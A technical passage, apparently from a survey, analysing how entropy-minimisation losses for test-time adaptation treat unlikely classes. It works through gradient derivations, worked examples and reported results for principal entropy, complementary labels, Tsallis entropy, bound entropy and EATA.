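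For any prediction, the cosine is never negative when the top class is correct and always negative when the true class lies below the dividing line. If the true class is a runner-up above the line, the cosine can have either sign. For the image with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 for two dog breeds and the remaining 0.3 spread over 998 other classes, the cosine is 0.50 if the first breed is correct, 0.06 if the second is, and −0.45 if one of the others is. The value for the second breed is slightly positive because the unlikely classes, the supposed source of noise, raise the entropy so much that the dividing line falls to 0.042. The second breed therefore goes up along with the first instead of being pushed down.

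### Errors that average out and errors that add up

Each update averages the gradient over a batch, which shrinks errors that are independent across images. With 64 images, such an error falls to about an eighth of its size for a single image. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the images share, and the next batch is likely to repeat it.

Part of the shared error depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a fraction $q_c$ of the images that receive the same prediction belong to class $c$, their labelled derivatives average $p_c - q_c$. When the probabilities are exactly right, this average is zero for every class, so training on labels would on average leave the logits unchanged, but entropy minimisation would still sharpen the prediction. Sharpening agrees with the labels on average only if the model is underconfident, meaning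 the classes it favours are correct more often than their probabilities imply.

The same formula defines what "unreliable" means for an unlikely class. Lowering the class's probability is right on average if the model overestimates it and wrong if the model underestimates it. A low probability alone doesn't show which is the case.

Ma and colleagues note that networks tend to be underconfident on shifted data, which would favour entropy minimisation. However, *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) plots Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and the error rises with corruption severity in both groups. Because accuracy is 100% among correct predictions and zero among incorrect ones, a larger error means lower confidence in the first group and higher confidence in the second. Severe corruption therefore seems to narrow the gap in confidence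 between right and wrong predictions that entropy minimisation relies on.

A wrong top class becomes a systematic error when many images share it. *CAMA* describes how this can happen in models such as CLIP. Corruption makes the features of different images more alike, and the paper proves that once these features are close enough to a common direction, every image in the batch has the same top class. Entropy minimisation then reinforces that class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* similarly finds that a shift can merge the clusters of distinct classes before adaptation begins, and that entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping.

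*Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* (2023) compares the gradients of samples that share a predicted label. Correctly classified samples had similar gradients, and the gradients of misclassified samples were less similar to these. Some of the error from wrong predictions may therefore cancel within a batch, particularly when samples from many different classes get the same wrong label.

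Huang and colleagues found that for a substantial share of the images CLIP misclassified under severe frost, the true class scored only slightly below the predicted one. Their loss raises all the classes near the top together, and for every number of rival classes they tried, it beat a version that raises only the top class. The classes that most need protection thus seem to be the close runners-up, and a method that drops only the least likely classes would still let the top class gain at their expense.

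The same experiments show how much a shared error can matter. On CIFAR-10-C, the near-top loss alone lowered CLIP's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.2%. Huang and colleagues then weakened the push for classes the model had already predicted often, and accuracy rose to 77.4%. On ImageNet-C, the near-top loss alone raised accuracy from 24.5% to 33.3%, and the correction for frequent classes added only about one point. The balance between the two kinds of error evidently varies between datasets.

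### How predictions change with class rank

Zhao and colleagues support their claim with two measurements on models that classify video clips from picture and sound. They use CAV-MAE, a transformer with a separate encoder for each input and a module that fuses their outputs.

The first measurement is a plot by class rank, where rank 1 is the most probable class. According to the caption, it shows the "test-time mean error", which increases with rank, but the text describes it as showing changes in the predicted probability. Zhao and colleagues don't give a formula for either quantity, name the dataset or report the values as numbers. Under both descriptions, they conclude that the most probable classes are the most robust to the shift.

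If this quantity is the absolute change in probability between a clean clip and its corrupted copy, it would be surprising for it to grow steadily with rank. Probabilities add up to one, so if the top class loses 0.3 and no other class loses anything, the others gain 0.3 between them, and none can change by more than the top class did. If it is the relative change, it could easily grow with rank, since going from 0.001 to 0.002 is already a doubling.

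Large relative changes in tiny probabilities may have little effect on the gradient, because each derivative contains the factor $p_c$. In the thousand-class example, doubling one unlikely class's probability from 0.0004 to 0.0008 would change its derivative by about 0.001, compared with a push of 1.755 on the top class. Hundreds of such changes could still add up, and a plot of error by rank can't show whether they do.

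An unstable probability also isn't enough to show that the push on a class is noise. The probability may move from one small value to another while the class remains wrong, and pushing it down is then correct throughout.

### How close the gradients come to the labelled one

The second measurement tests the claim much more directly. On Kinetics50-C, a set of corrupted clips of human actions in 50 classes, Zhao and colleagues computed the cross-entropy gradient with true labels and compared it with the gradients of full entropy and principal entropy. Their plot of the cosine similarities for several corruptions shows that principal entropy's gradients are closer to the true-label gradients than full entropy's are. The paper gives no averages, so the size of the difference can only be estimated from the plot.

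This is the right quantity to measure, and the result supports leaving unlikely classes out. But it doesn't show that the noise came from those classes' predictions. Removing some classes from the sum also changes the push on those that remain, which could explain the improvement.

The plot also combines clips the model classifies correctly with clips it gets wrong. Without adaptation, CAV-MAE's accuracy on Kinetics50-C with severely corrupted video averages 59.9%, so about two clips in five have a wrong top class. In the five-class example, the cosine falls from 0.81 to −0.40 or below when the top class is wrong. If real clips behave similarly, this difference accounts for much of the spread, and plotting the two groups separately would be more informative. A remedy that helps only on correctly classified clips would make good updates slightly better and leave the harmful ones unchanged.

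### Low probability as evidence of what an input is not

A different line of research treats unlikely classes as the most trustworthy part of a prediction. It grew out of complementary-label learning, which means training on examples labelled with one or more classes they do *not* belong to (Wang, Ishida and colleagues, 2023, *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*). The training method is called negative learning. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) applies it to training examples whose given labels look wrong, because it is easier to find a class an example does not belong to than to find its correct class. With a thousand classes, a class picked at random is incorrect 99.9% of the time.

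Han, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied the idea at test time in *Rethinking Precision of Pseudo Label*. They call the set of classes below a probability threshold the complementary label, which is correct if the true class is not in the set. If the probabilities in the five-class example were exact, ruling out classes 3, 4 and 5 would be correct 80% of the time, while choosing class 1 would be correct only 50% of the time. With exact probabilities, ruling out classes is always at least as likely to be correct as choosing the top class, provided the top class is not ruled out. Distribution shift makes the probabilities inexact, but when Han and colleagues measured accuracy at test time, the complementary labels were still correct more often than the top predictions.

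Statements about what an image doesn't show are right more often partly because they carry less information. For example, most photographs don't show a truck. Han and colleagues tested how well a small network could learn from such statements by training it on CIFAR-10 with labels known to be false. Four false labels per image gave 64.9% accuracy, six gave 73.5% and eight gave 78.4%, compared with 81.7% for ordinary labels. Negative evidence can therefore train a reasonable classifier, but approaching the accuracy of ordinary labels takes a lot of it.

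The enhanced method lowers the probabilities of the complementary classes, giving more weight to those furthest below the threshold, and leaves ambiguous classes alone. Like Tent, it updates only the batch-norm layers. The table gives average accuracy in percent over 19 corruptions at the highest severity.

| Test stream | New statistics only | Tent | Complementary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, single corruptions | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.1 |
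| CIFAR-100-C, single corruptions | 56.7 | 63.3 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C, continual | 78.2 | 76.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100-C, continual | 56.7 | 58.6 | 64.5 |

The gains are larger on the continual streams, where Tent has more time to reinforce its own mistakes. But Han and colleagues report only the better of two threshold rules in each setting. A fixed threshold did better on single corruptions but failed on the continual CIFAR-100-C stream, where the model could no longer classify the later corruptions. The rule that worked there sets each class's threshold at the 75th percentile of its probabilities over the last 200 images. Low probability is therefore good evidence only if the threshold is sensible and adapts as the model changes.

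Han and colleagues learn from the unlikely classes and ignore the likely ones, while Zhao and colleagues do roughly the reverse. Both report higher accuracy than Tent on their own benchmarks, so better accuracy alone can't establish that unlikely classes are noise.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. *Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation without Source Data* (2021), which applies negative learning to the classification of individual pixels, divides the classes below the top prediction into three groups. Those ranked near the top have a high chance of being correct, so using them as negatives accumulates errors. For those at the bottom, the loss goes to zero and there is almost nothing left to learn. The paper therefore takes its negatives from the middle. The labelled gradient also vanishes for the least likely wrong classes, because it equals their probability $p_c$. On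 this view, pushing down the least likely classes is mostly correct and mostly redundant. Dropping that push should therefore do little harm, but also little good unless the full entropy gives it too much weight.

### From audio-visual models to image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues' gradient comparison is good evidence that full entropy can be a worse guide than a shortened sum, but it covers only one architecture and one dataset, and the result may not carry over to image classifiers. ImageNet-C has 20 times as many classes as Kinetics50-C, so its tail could matter more, or could spread so evenly that it hardly changes the gradient's direction. Zhao and colleagues also update the layer that computes attention within the fusion module, which has about 1.8 million parameters, while Tent updates about 0.2 million parameters in the same model's normalisation layers. The same push on a logit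 can have quite different effects depending on which of these weights are updated.

The nearest evidence from an image classifier is the advantage of own-class references in *STAG*, but it is only indirect. A direct test would repeat the cosine measurement on ImageNet-C for the scale and shift parameters of the network's normalisation layers, separating images whose top class is right from those whose top class is wrong. Until someone reports such a test, it is reasonable to treat noise from unlikely classes as a plausible source of error in image classifiers, though probably a smaller one than reinforcing a wrong top class.

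## Leaving unlikely classes out of the entropy

Principal entropy minimisation uses every test sample but drops the low-probability classes from each sample's entropy. Zhao and colleagues present it as an alternative to methods that handle noise by selecting samples, which they think may not make full use of the test data. However, dropping a class's term from the sum doesn't stop the loss from moving that class's logit, and sometimes reverses the direction in which it moves.

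### The method step by step

For each batch of audio-visual clips, the method works as follows.

1. The model combines sound and picture, and softmax gives each class a probability.
2. For each clip, the method ranks the classes by probability. A class's rank is the number of classes at least as likely as it, counting itself.
3. It keeps the set $S$ of classes with ranks up to $k$.
4. It sums $-p \log p$ over the kept classes, using their original probabilities.
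5. It adds the other losses, described below, and takes one optimiser step.

The principal entropy of a clip is therefore

$$G = -\sum_{i \in S} p_i \log p_i$$

For each clip, Zhao and colleagues keep about 8 of the 50 classes in Kinetics50-C and 30 in VGGSound-C, a second set of corrupted clips. The kept classes differ from clip to clip, but their number is fixed within each dataset, so they keep about 8 classes for a Kinetics50-C clip whether 1 or 20 are plausible.

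Ranking the classes takes very little time. The full method processes 87.3 clips per second, compared with 88.2 for READ, an earlier audio-visual method that updates the same number of weights.

### The gradient of a shortened sum

Let $P$ be the total probability of the kept classes. Differentiating $G$ through the softmax, as for the full entropy, gives

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c\,(-\log p_c - 1 + P - G) & \text{if } c \text{ is kept} \\ p_c\,(P - G) & \text{if } c \text{ is excluded} \end{cases}$$

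If every class is kept, $P = 1$ and $G = H$, and the first line becomes the ordinary entropy gradient.

The logits of excluded classes still have a gradient because they appear in the softmax denominator. Raising an excluded class's logit takes probability away from the kept classes, which changes $G$. Gradient descent lowers the excluded logits when $P > G$ and raises them when $P < G$.

The ratio $G/P$ is the average surprise, $-\log p$, of the kept classes, weighted by probability. Excluded classes therefore rise whenever this average is above 1. This always happens when the top class has a probability below $1/e$, about 37%, because every kept class then has a surprise above 1.

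When $P$ is larger than $G$, truncation removes one source of error, the full entropy's excessive push on the least likely classes. Principal entropy then pushes each excluded class down in proportion to its probability, as training on true labels would if the class is wrong. When $G$ is larger than $P$, principal entropy pushes every wrong excluded class up instead of down.

### Fifty classes and an uncertain prediction

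Suppose a model with 50 classes gives eight of them a probability of 0.06 each and spreads the remaining 0.52 evenly over the other 42. With $k = 8$, the kept classes have $P = 0.48$ and $G \approx 1.35$. The table lists the derivative for each class, and gradient descent moves each logit in the direction opposite to the sign of its derivative.

| Loss | Each of the 8 likely classes | Each of the 42 unlikely classes |
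|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | −0.049 | 0.009 |
| Principal entropy | 0.057 | −0.011 |

Minimising full entropy shifts probability from the other classes to the eight likely ones. Minimising principal entropy shifts it the other way, and a descent step of size one on the logits reduces the total probability of the eight likely classes from 0.48 to 0.46.

This happens because $-p \log p$ grows with $p$ until $p$ reaches 0.37. When all the kept probabilities are below that, moving probability out of the kept classes can lower the loss. If all 50 classes became nearly equally likely, the top eight would hold 0.16 of the probability between them and the principal entropy would be 0.63, less than half its starting value. With 50 classes, a flat prediction maximises full entropy but is a local minimum of principal entropy.

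The excluded classes can still rise when one class is a clear favourite. If the top class has a probability of 0.5 and the other 49 share the rest almost evenly, $P$ is 0.57 and $G$ is 0.67, so the excluded classes rise slightly. The classes ranked second to eighth fall, each with a derivative of 0.036. The ninth class has practically the same probability as the eighth, but its logit rises because it is excluded from the entropy.

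Zhao and colleagues don't discuss this reversal, but it follows from their printed formula, and their algorithm has no step that rescales the probabilities. An implementation that rescaled them would behave differently.

The reversal might be useful, since an unclear clip would no longer push the model towards its own guess. Liang and colleagues note that a few methods deliberately maximise entropy, for example on samples of classes the model has never seen. But those methods choose which samples to treat this way, while in principal entropy minimisation the samples affected are a side effect of $k$ and the shape of the prediction.

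### Rescaling or pooling the rest

Rescaling the kept probabilities to sum to one, $q_i = p_i / P$, and taking the entropy of $q$ is one way to remove the excluded classes from the loss. The division cancels the softmax denominator, so $q$ depends only on the kept logits. Excluded logits then have zero gradient, and the kept ones have the ordinary entropy gradient with $q$ in place of $p$. In the 50-class example, the eight likely classes are equally probable, so the rescaled loss gives no update.

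Rescaling fits the stated aim of excluding unreliable classes better than the printed formula does, but it discards the total probability of the kept classes. Two kept classes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 give the same loss as two with 0.05 and 0.03, although in the second case the excluded classes have 92% of the probability.

Another option is to pool the excluded classes into one extra class with probability $R = 1 - P$. The loss is then $H_{\text{pool}} = G - R \log R$, and its derivatives are

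$$\frac{\partial H_{\text{pool}}}{\partial z_c} = \begin{cases} p_c\,(-\log p_c - H_{\text{pool}}) & \text{if } c \text{ is kept} \\ p_c\,(-\log R - H_{\text{pool}}) & \text{if } c \text{ is excluded} \end{cases}$$

Pooling keeps the total probability of the unlikely classes but discards how it is spread among them. In the 50-class example, the pool has probability 0.52, far more than any single class, so entropy minimisation raises the pool's probability further. The derivatives are 0.067 for each likely class and −0.013 for each unlikely one, which makes the reversal slightly stronger than under principal entropy.

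The same choice arises in distillation, where a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities, often for only the top $k$ words to save computation. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) compares rescaling and pooling in a small simulated language model with a vocabulary of 64. When the student chose the top $k$, rescaling left its entropy roughly independent of $k$ early in training, while pooling increased the entropy as $k$ shrank. The same pattern appeared in a language model with 7 billion parameters learning to answer chemistry questions. In the simulation, the early pattern reversed when the teacher chose the top $k$. These results don't carry over directly to entropy minimisation, which has no teacher to match, but they show that the treatment of excluded classes can matter as much as the value of $k$.

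### A sharper bet on the top class

The next table compares these losses on the prediction (0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05), with $k = 2$ for the last three. The columns on the right show the cosine similarity between each loss's gradient and the gradient from true labels.

| Loss | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Classes 4 and 5, each | Cosine, class 1 true | Cosine, class 2 true | Cosine, class 3 true |
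|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | −0.272 | −0.010 | 0.106 | 0.088 | 0.81 | −0.40 | −0.66 |
| Principal entropy | −0.107 | 0.089 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.98 | −0.94 | −0.23 |
| Rescaled | −0.120 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | −0.98 | −0.13 |
| Pooled | −0.168 | 0.052 | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.96 | −0.68 | −0.58 |

Truncation shifts most of the downward push from the three unlikely classes onto the runner-up, which increases the model's confidence in its top class. The principal entropy update points in almost exactly the same direction as an update using the true label if the top class is correct, but in almost exactly the opposite direction if the runner-up is correct.

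Under principal entropy, a kept class rises only if its probability is above $e^{-(G + R)}$, which is 0.40 here, compared with 0.29 under full entropy. Truncation raises this threshold for any $k$ of at least two, because the excluded classes then rank third or lower. Each has a probability of at most one third and a surprise above 1, so together they contribute more than $R$ to the full entropy.

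If the true class is ranked third or lower, truncation makes the update less harmful because the update barely moves the excluded classes. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, the cosine would average 0.17 for principal entropy and 0.16 for full entropy. In this example, then, truncation makes good updates better and some bad ones much worse, but the average hardly changes.

The effect is stronger for the image with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 on two dog breeds and the remaining 0.3 spread over the other 998 classes.

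| True class | Full entropy | Principal entropy, $k = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| First breed | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Second breed | 0.06 | −0.98 |
| One of the other 998 | −0.45 | −0.03 |

Truncation favours the first breed here, although its probability is only 0.4 against 0.3 for the second. This is risky if the true class is often a close runner-up, as Huang and colleagues found for CLIP under severe frost.

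Zhao and colleagues plot an improvement in cosine similarity, which we would expect if the top class is usually correct. Updates could still be worse for clips where the second-ranked class is correct.

### Which samples dominate the update

Truncation also keeps the long tail of unlikely classes from multiplying a sample's influence. In the thousand-class example with a top probability of 0.6, full entropy pushes the top class 18 times as hard when the remaining probability is spread evenly as when it all belongs to one other class. Under principal entropy with $k = 8$, the two pushes are 0.129 and 0.097, a ratio of 1.3.

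The dog-breed image's gradient shrinks even more, to about a fifteenth of its length under full entropy. Truncation keeps the image, but the image has little effect on the weights unless the optimiser scales the step back up.

This suggests a second explanation for any benefit. The predictions for unlikely classes may not be especially noisy, and truncation may instead help by stopping samples with widely spread predictions from dominating each batch. The benefit would then come from changing how much each sample counts, although the method selects among classes.

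### Testing truncation on its own

Zhao and colleagues pair principal entropy with attention bootstrapping. Under a distribution shift, the attention scores between sound and picture fall more than the scores within each, which makes it harder for the model to combine the two. Attention bootstrapping adds a loss that pulls the distribution of the between-modality scores towards that of the within-modality scores.

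The full method raises accuracy on the corrupted videos of Kinetics50-C from 59.9% to 65.0%, but truncation can't take credit for all of this. To separate the components, Zhao and colleagues compared four versions on Kinetics50-C:

- a basic version with the trainable attention layer and READ's training objective
- a version with attention bootstrapping
- a version with attention bootstrapping and full entropy
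- the complete method, with attention bootstrapping and principal entropy

Comparing the last two is the fairest test of truncation because both use attention bootstrapping. Principal entropy did better than full entropy. Attention bootstrapping brought a significant improvement by itself, and adding full entropy to it helped only marginally. Zhao and colleagues show these results in a bar chart without printing the accuracies, so readers can only estimate from the plot how much truncation contributed.

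Truncation also makes the entropy gradient smaller, which is a possible confound because it gives more relative weight to attention bootstrapping and to the class-balancing loss, which follows READ. Running full entropy at a lower weight would help to show whether the gain comes from leaving out unlikely classes or from weakening the entropy term. A version with rescaled probabilities would be another useful control, since it completely removes the push on excluded classes.

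Zhao and colleagues also varied $k$. The table gives average accuracy in percent over five corruptions: glass blur, zoom blur, elastic stretching and pixelation in the picture, and crowd noise in the sound.

| $k$ | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.64 | 70.87 | 70.96 | 70.95 | 70.94 |

Accuracy varies by only 0.32 percentage points across the tested values of $k$, and barely changes from 8 to 10. The exact value of $k$ therefore seems unimportant near the chosen setting, which is reassuring because the method has no labels for tuning it. But the test covers only values from 6 to 10, and there are 50 classes. If unlikely classes add noise, accuracy should fall as $k$ grows towards 50, and results for 20, 30 and 40 would show where the decline begins. Results for 2 or 3 would show whether favouring the top class more strongly reduces accuracy.

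### Smoother ways to change the weights

Truncation either counts a class or drops it, but a loss can also adjust the weights of unlikely classes by degrees. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes DomainAdaptor, which adds a temperature to the entropy loss. Dividing the logits by a temperature below one shrinks small probabilities relative to large ones, and a temperature above one does the opposite.

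Tsallis entropy controls the weights with a parameter $q$:

$$H_q = \frac{1}{1-q}\Big(\sum_c p_c^q - 1\Big), \qquad \frac{\partial H_q}{\partial z_c} = \frac{q}{1-q}\Big(p_c^q - p_c \sum_j p_j^q\Big)$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the Tsallis entropy becomes the ordinary entropy. Small probabilities get less weight when $q$ is above 1 and more when it is between 0 and 1. At $q = 2$ the entropy reduces to $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$. Minimising this is equivalent, up to scale, to using the maximum squares loss, which Liang and colleagues list among the alternatives to entropy minimisation.

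In the five-class example, different values of $q$ give these cosines with the labelled gradient:

| $q$ | Class 1 true | Class 2 true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | −0.27 |
| 1 (ordinary entropy) | 0.81 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.93 | −0.62 |

Raising $q$ to 2 gives unlikely classes less weight, which is a milder form of truncation. It again improves the update when the top class is correct and worsens it when the runner-up is correct.

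Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation*, set the Tsallis entropy parameter below 1, which increases the weight of small probabilities. They do this because CLIP learned from web data in which some classes are much rarer than others, so it underestimates the rare ones. They call these tail classes, meaning classes that are rare in the training data, not classes that rank low in one prediction.

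Their method makes 64 randomly altered versions of an image, keeps the 10% with the lowest Tsallis entropy and averages their predictions. It doesn't use gradient descent to minimise the entropy, and the model's weights never change. A low $q$ favours versions that leave few classes as candidates. Suppose one version splits its probability evenly between two classes, while another gives one class 0.95 and spreads 0.05 evenly over 999 others. Ordinary entropy is lower for the second, at 0.54 against 0.69. With $q = 0.5$, Tsallis entropy is far lower for the first, at 0.83 against 14.1.

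The full method gives each class its own $q$, based on a running estimate of the model's bias. With the same separate bias correction applied to all three measures, a CLIP vision transformer reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Entropy used to choose versions | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0 | 64.1 |
| Tsallis, one $q$ for all classes | 71.6 | 64.8 |
| Tsallis, a separate $q$ for each class | 71.8 | 65.5 |

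The gains are modest, but they suggest that small probabilities can help identify which versions of an image to trust. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues' claim about gradients, because a term can help rank predictions and still be a poor guide for updating weights.

### Raising several likely classes together

Truncation changes how the loss treats unlikely classes, but it may not do enough to preserve the probability of the second most likely class. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) addresses photographs with several correct labels, such as a keyboard, a phone and a mouse on one desk. The problem is unavoidable there because ordinary entropy minimisation favours the top class at the expense of the other correct ones.

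They tested TPT, one of the crop-selection methods for CLIP, on photographs from the COCO dataset, using mean average precision to measure how well the model separates images with a label from those without it. On photographs with eight or more labels, TPT lowered the score from 41.1 for unadapted CLIP to 37.4. On photographs with one or two labels, the score was almost unchanged, at 62.9 compared with 62.8.

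Bound entropy minimisation changes the logits before computing the entropy. It adds a constant to each of the top $k$ logits so that they all equal the largest one, and no gradient flows through these constants. The top $k$ classes then have the same probability, and the update pushes their logits up equally. All the other classes stay in the entropy sum.

With $k = 2$, binding turns the five-class prediction into roughly (0.417, 0.417, 0.083, 0.042, 0.042), and the derivatives are (−0.136, −0.136, 0.107, 0.082, 0.082). The cosine with the labelled gradient is 0.31 if class 1 is correct and 0.21 if class 2 is. Binding loses much of the benefit of a correct top prediction, but the update still points in a roughly useful direction when the runner-up is correct. If class 3 is correct, the cosine is −0.74, slightly worse than the −0.66 for full entropy.

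The method has to estimate how many labels each photograph has, so it finds the most similar caption in a collection of 300,000 written by a language model and counts the classes that caption mentions. It also uses the captions as extra training examples, which seems to help more than the binding. In tests with two CLIP networks on two datasets, adding caption training to TPT raised mean average precision by 2.5 to 3.8 points, while binding added 0.3 to 0.8 points across all the versions tested.

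## EATA: keeping confident and varied samples

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, short for efficient anti-forgetting test-time adaptation, to fix two problems with Tent. Tent runs a backward pass for every test image, which takes time, and the adapted model gets worse at classifying clean images. Like Tent, EATA computes the entropy over every class, but it updates the model only on images whose predictions are confident enough and different enough from earlier ones. It also adds a penalty that keeps important weights near their original values.

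### Which images are worth learning from

The filter came from an experiment with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, which the unadapted network classifies with 27.6% accuracy. Niu and colleagues sorted the images by entropy, ran Tent on a chosen percentage from either the lowest or the highest end, and tested the adapted model on all the images. Adapting on low-entropy images improved accuracy more than adapting on high-entropy ones, and adapting on images with very high entropy could lower it.

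Niu and colleagues suggest that uncertain predictions give biased and unreliable gradients. This is plausible, because an uncertain prediction is more likely to have the wrong top class, and raising the wrong class's probability is the largest error in the entropy gradient. But the experiment measures accuracy, not gradients, and covers one corruption on one network. *The Entropy Enigma* concluded from its own removal experiments that the entropy of individual images matters less than this explanation implies.

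### The threshold and the weight

A model working online can't sort images it hasn't seen yet, so EATA compares each image's entropy $H$ with a fixed threshold, $E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$. This is 2.76 for 1,000 classes and 0.92 for ten. The image's loss then gets the weight

$$S_{\text{ent}} = \begin{cases} e^{E_0 - H} & \text{if } H < E_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weight is close to 1 just below the threshold and rises to 15.8 for a completely certain prediction when there are 1,000 classes. It acts as a constant multiplier, so no gradient flows through it.

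The weight partly offsets the vanishing gradient of confident predictions, which Ma and colleagues call reward collapse. Here is the gradient on the top class's logit when a thousand-class model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other classes.

| Probability of the top class | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 3.44 | 2.68 | 1.02 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
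| Weight | 0 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Push in Tent | 1.76 | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Push in EATA | 0 | 1.76 | 4.70 | 1.59 | 0.22 |

In Tent, an image with a top probability of 0.7 produces a gradient 14 times as large as an image at 0.99 does. In EATA, the two gradients are nearly equal, and images around 0.9 produce the largest ones.

It isn't obvious that confident images should count for more. *SPeaR* (2026), which adapts a much smaller set of parameters, instead skips confident batches, those with mean entropy below a threshold, on the grounds that they offer little correction but keep moving the parameters. The average gain from skipping them was small, however, and the paper still treats EATA as a strong baseline.

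EATA also takes larger steps than Tent at the same learning rate, because the weight of an image that passes is always above 1. To check whether larger steps alone could explain EATA's advantage, Niu and colleagues raised Tent's learning rate. On Gaussian noise at severity 3, a fourfold increase cut Tent's error from 45.3% to 43.9%, about halfway to EATA's 42.6%. At severity 5, the same increase raised Tent's error from 71.6% to 72.2%, and a tenfold increase raised it to 87.1%, while EATA's was 65.0%. Step size may therefore explain part of the gain under moderate noise, but not under severe noise.

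### Skipping images that resemble earlier ones

Two images with similar predictions produce similar logit gradients, so Niu and colleagues considered it wasteful to learn from both. Storing every earlier prediction would take too much memory. EATA instead keeps a running average $m$ of the predictions it has adapted on, in which each batch's mean prediction $\bar y$ contributes a tenth:

$$m_t = 0.1\,\bar y_t + 0.9\,m_{t-1}$$

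EATA updates the model on an image only if the cosine similarity between the image's prediction and the running average is below a limit, which is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. After many truck images, for example, the average shifts towards the truck class and EATA starts to skip further truck images. This should also slow the drift towards a single class.

The test also measures confidence, although that isn't its stated purpose. If the running average is perfectly even over $C$ classes, its cosine similarity with a prediction $p$ is

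$$\cos(p, m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}\,\lVert p \rVert}$$

The Euclidean length $\lVert p \rVert$ is 1 for a one-hot prediction and shrinks as the probability spreads out. If the running average is uniform over 1,000 classes, a one-hot prediction has a cosine of 0.032 with it and passes, while an even split over ten classes has a cosine of 0.10 and fails. These values are approximate because a real running average is never perfectly uniform, but on ImageNet the cosine test probably removes some uncertain predictions that the entropy threshold lets through.

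### What the two tests contribute

Niu and colleagues added the steps one at a time on Gaussian noise with ResNet-50. The table gives accuracy in percent and the number of images, out of 50,000, that went through a backward pass.

| Images that update the model | Severity 3, accuracy | Severity 3, images | Severity 5, accuracy | Severity 5, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, equally weighted (Tent) | 54.7 | 50,000 | 28.4 | 50,000 |
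| Those below the threshold, weighted | 57.0 | 37,943 | 34.3 | 26,694 |
| Those that also pass the cosine test | 57.4 | 29,051 | 35.0 | 19,121 |

The threshold and the weight bring most of the accuracy gain, and the cosine test mainly saves computation. Niu and colleagues added the threshold and the weight together, so the experiment can't tell which of them matters more. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, report a larger gain at severity 5, from 33.4% to 49.6% with the threshold and weight and to 50.4% with the cosine test. (Their caption names ResNet-50, but the figures match the paper's results for a vision transformer.)

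With both tests applied, EATA makes an average of 35,379 backward passes per corruption at severity 1 and 26,031 at severity 5, across 15 corruptions. The model learns from fewer images as the corruption gets worse, even though it then has more to gain from adapting.

Halving the number of backward passes reduces the running time only slightly. On one graphics processor, Tent took 113 seconds for 50,000 images and EATA took 102. PyTorch, the software library that Niu and colleagues used, computes gradients for a whole batch even when some images have a weight of zero. EATA therefore has to run a prediction pass on the full batch and then a second forward and backward pass on the selected images.

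### What happens to unlikely classes

EATA's entropy threshold handles unlikely classes only indirectly, by discarding images where these classes together add a lot to the entropy. The next table shows the results of both tests on five predictions over 1,000 classes, assuming the running average is uniform across classes.

| Prediction | Entropy | Below 2.76? | Cosine | Below 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
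| 0.6 and 0.4 on two classes | 0.67 | yes | 0.044 | yes |
| 0.9 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 1.02 | yes | 0.035 | yes |
| 0.1 on each of ten classes | 2.30 | yes | 0.100 | no |
| 0.4 and 0.3 on two classes, the rest spread evenly | 3.16 | no | 0.063 | no |
| 0.6 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 3.44 | no | 0.053 | no |

If the probability outside the top class is spread evenly, an image passes the threshold only when its top class has a probability of at least 0.69. If that probability is all on one other class, every image passes. The threshold therefore removes many of the long-tailed predictions that have an outsized influence on Tent's updates. Like truncation, it may help partly by limiting that influence.

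Entropy is a poor guide to whether the top class is correct. If the probabilities are accurate, the long-tailed prediction in the last row is right 60% of the time and the ten-way split only 10% of the time, but the threshold keeps only the ten-way split. An exactly even split does no harm because its gradient is zero. But if one of the ten classes has a probability of 0.19 and the others have 0.09 each, the entropy is 2.27, still below the threshold, and minimising it raises the probability of a class that is wrong 81% of the time. On ImageNet the cosine test would probably stop this update. Even so, *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that many images that pass entropy filters have the wrong top class.

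EATA still includes every class in the entropy sum for the images it keeps. Its weight multiplies an image's whole gradient, so the unlikely classes contribute the same share of that gradient as in Tent. When the tail probabilities are uneven, the excessive push on the least likely classes remains. Only a change to the loss, such as truncation, could remove it.

### Holding important weights in place

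Over a long stream, even updates from carefully chosen images can carry the weights far from their original values. EATA limits this with a penalty on changes to the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers:

$$L = S(x)\,H(x) + \beta \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^o)^2$$

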